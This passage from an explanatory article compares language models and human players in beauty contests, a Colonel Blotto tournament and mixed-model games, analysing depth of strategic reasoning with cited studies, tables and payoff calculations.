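Llama guessed too low in all four contests, often by a wide margin, which fits the university's account. Gemini guessed too low in three. The two GPT models guessed too high in three, so they would more often have lost by reasoning at too low a level.

In 16 of the 20 cases, the model's average guess was closer to the target than the human average. This gives some support to Dolan's version, but the prize goes to the closest of 18 guesses. A model that misses by 3 can be closer than the human average and still lose to someone who misses by 1.

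A model's average guess also doesn't show how much its individual guesses vary. Against the first-year students, Llama's and Gemini's averages were about equally far from the target, at 3.6 below and 3.8 above. But Llama's guesses had a standard deviation of 10.2, compared with 2.9 for Gemini, so Llama's typical guess was much further from the target. To estimate a model's chance of winning, someone could draw 17 guesses at random from the original human records, add one of the model's guesses, find the winner, and repeat thousands of times.

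In the two-player contests, the lower guess always wins, so a model cannot guess too low. When people played this version, about 37% of the conference audience chose 0. A player who chooses 0 against them wins outright 63% of the time and shares the prize otherwise, for an average of about 82% of the prize. Any positive guess loses to everyone who chose 0, so it can earn at most 63%. Against the students, of whom 10% chose 0, a guess of 0 earns an average of 95% and a positive guess at most 90%. Llama's guesses averaged 0.88 against the conference audience, so it would have done well there, but guessing near 0 would have done badly against the same kind of audience in a group of 18.

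The best evidence that some models overrate people comes from a contest in which the target was half of the highest guess. With 15 undergraduates as opponents, one high guess is enough to raise the target. Gemini's average guess was 15.8, which would be right only if no student guessed above about 32. Llama's was 6.5, which would be right only if no student guessed above 13. But Nagel's undergraduates averaged 27 when the target was half of the average, and people tend to guess higher when the target depends on the highest guess. The highest of 15 guesses would almost certainly have been well above 32.

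The models' explanations give some idea of why these two guessed so low. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort each model's 800 explanations by type of reasoning. The table combines two of their categories: appeals to the equilibrium, and reasoning that repeats the steps indefinitely to arrive at 0.

| Model | Explanations that lead to 0 | Explanations that stop after a finite number of steps |
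|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 96% |

The two models that most often guessed too low also most often reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of 0. Much of their shortfall probably comes from going straight to the equilibrium rather than from overestimating people's depth of reasoning by one level. The explanations do not show whether these models expected their opponents to play the equilibrium or answered without considering their opponents. Some of the guesses may also reflect the role the prompt gave the models.

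### A tournament where the middle of the ladder did best

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in a game with far more possible moves. Two candidates each divide up to 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the one who wins more states wins the match. In a tournament, every submitted plan plays every other plan once.

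The simplest plan is to split the trips evenly, with 11 in eight states and 12 in the ninth. Dagaev and colleagues call this level 0. A level 1 player gives up one state and can beat the even split 8 to 1 by putting at least 12 trips in each of the others. Each further level gives up another state to strengthen the rest. Levels 1 to 4 all beat the even split, though at level 4 the player concentrates on five states and wins only 5 to 4. At level 5 only four strong states remain, so a player who leaves the others empty loses to the even split.

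The first tournament had 205 plans, all from people. The second added one plan from each of several popular models, and the third had 207 plans from people and 207 from models. People took the top ten places in both mixed tournaments. In the table, which covers the third tournament, a strong state is one with more than 11 trips.

| Level | Strong states | Share of people | Share of models | States won per match by people's plans |
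|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.8% | 27.1% | 3.29 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 5.62 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.8% | 3.9% | 5.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.2% | 3.9% | 5.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 48.3% | 18.8% | 4.86 |
| 5 or more | 2 to 4 | 26.5% | 13.0% | 4.27 |

Dagaev and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning helps only at the right level, which here is level 4. In their statistical analysis, people at level 4 scored 34 to 44 points more than those at level 0 in each tournament, while people at levels 1 to 3 did no better than those at level 0. Yet in the third tournament, level-1 and level-2 plans won the most states per match.

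The two results can both be right. Winning a match 8 to 1 is worth no more than winning it 5 to 4, so a plan that beats even splits by a wide margin and narrowly loses to better plans will win many states but fewer matches. The size of the estimates also suggests that the points in the analysis come from the overall leaderboard, which gave nothing to plans outside the top 100. If so, the analysis shows which level was most likely to reach the top, and is less informative about average results. Only three people played at level 1, so the estimate for that level is very uncertain.

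The most successful plans concentrated on five strong states but also put a few trips into the weak ones. The winner of the first two tournaments put 21, 21, 17, 13 and 13 trips into the strong states and 5, 4, 3 and 3 into the others. These smaller numbers win weak states from opponents who put only 0, 1 or 2 trips there. The same plan came fourth in the third tournament, and people generally changed their plans little when models joined. People's advantage seems to have come from plans that work against many kinds of opponent rather than from adjusting to a particular one.

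Most of the models played too shallowly. The listed shares for models add up to 72.5%, and the other 27.5% of plans must have had no strong states, meaning states with more than 11 trips, because nine strong states would need at least 108 trips and only 100 were available. More than half of the models' plans therefore had at most one strong state. An even split can be a good choice because it beats opponents who put all their trips into four states or fewer, but few people concentrated their trips that much. Many of the models may simply have divided 100 by nine.

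The title *Not Yet: Humans Outperform LLMs in a Colonel Blotto Tournament* describes the average model better than the best ones. Each of the 414 plans in the third tournament played 413 matches. The published results for each model imply that models won about 175 matches on average and people about 238, counting a tie as half a win. But Gemini 2.5 Pro won 294, Grok 4 won 291, GPT-5 won 277 and o3 won 268, so all four did better than the average person. The models' average included several small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and all the plans date from late 2025.

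### Mixed groups of models

A model's best depth changes again when its opponents are other models. Siting Estee Lu, in Economics and Business Review (2025), studied two-thirds beauty contests among models from 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. In six-round contests where the models could see earlier results, GPT-4 played at a higher average level than GPT-3.5 from the second round onwards, but GPT-3.5 earned the highest average payoff of all the models in every round. GPT-4 apparently chose numbers that were too low given what the rest of the group chose.

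Lu then put GPT-3.5 or PaLM in groups of ten with programs that always guessed 0, and told the models in the prompt that some opponents would do this. In single-round contests, GPT-3.5 had played at about level 1 and PaLM at about level 0. Here, PaLM earned about as much as GPT-3.5 and sometimes more, though its results varied more. When there were few other models in the group, PaLM sometimes jumped straight to 0 in the second round, while GPT-3.5 lowered its guesses gradually.

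The programs are a clear case of playing the equilibrium out of habit, and a short calculation shows when that pays. Suppose a share m of the group are models that all guess the same positive number g, and the rest guess 0. The target is then (2/3)mg. It is closer to g than to 0 only if it is above g/2, which means

m > 3/4

With one or five models in a group of ten, the programs win unless the models also choose 0. With nine models, the models win and the lone program gets nothing. This matches Lu's results for GPT-3.5, which earned nothing in groups with five models but did better in groups with nine.

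In the last set of contests, GPT-3.5 and PaLM played each other in different proportions over five rounds. PaLM kept guessing around 50 when all ten players were PaLM, but its guesses fell when even one GPT-3.5 player joined. GPT-3.5 earned more than PaLM when at least half of the group was PaLM, so deeper play earned more when there were enough shallow opponents. This advantage did not appear at once, because PaLM often won early rounds by guessing 50. If nobody guessed above 50, the target could be at most 33, so a guess of 33 would have beaten 50 in those rounds. GPT-3.5 must therefore have started with something other than its usual level-1 guess of 33.

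Suppose nine players guess 50 and a tenth, who reasons more deeply, guesses g. The target is then 30 + g/15, and any g between about 11.5 and 50 wins the whole prize. Levels 1, 2 and 3 guess 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8, so they all earn the same. Level 4 guesses 9.9 and earns nothing, as does a player who chooses the equilibrium answer of 0.
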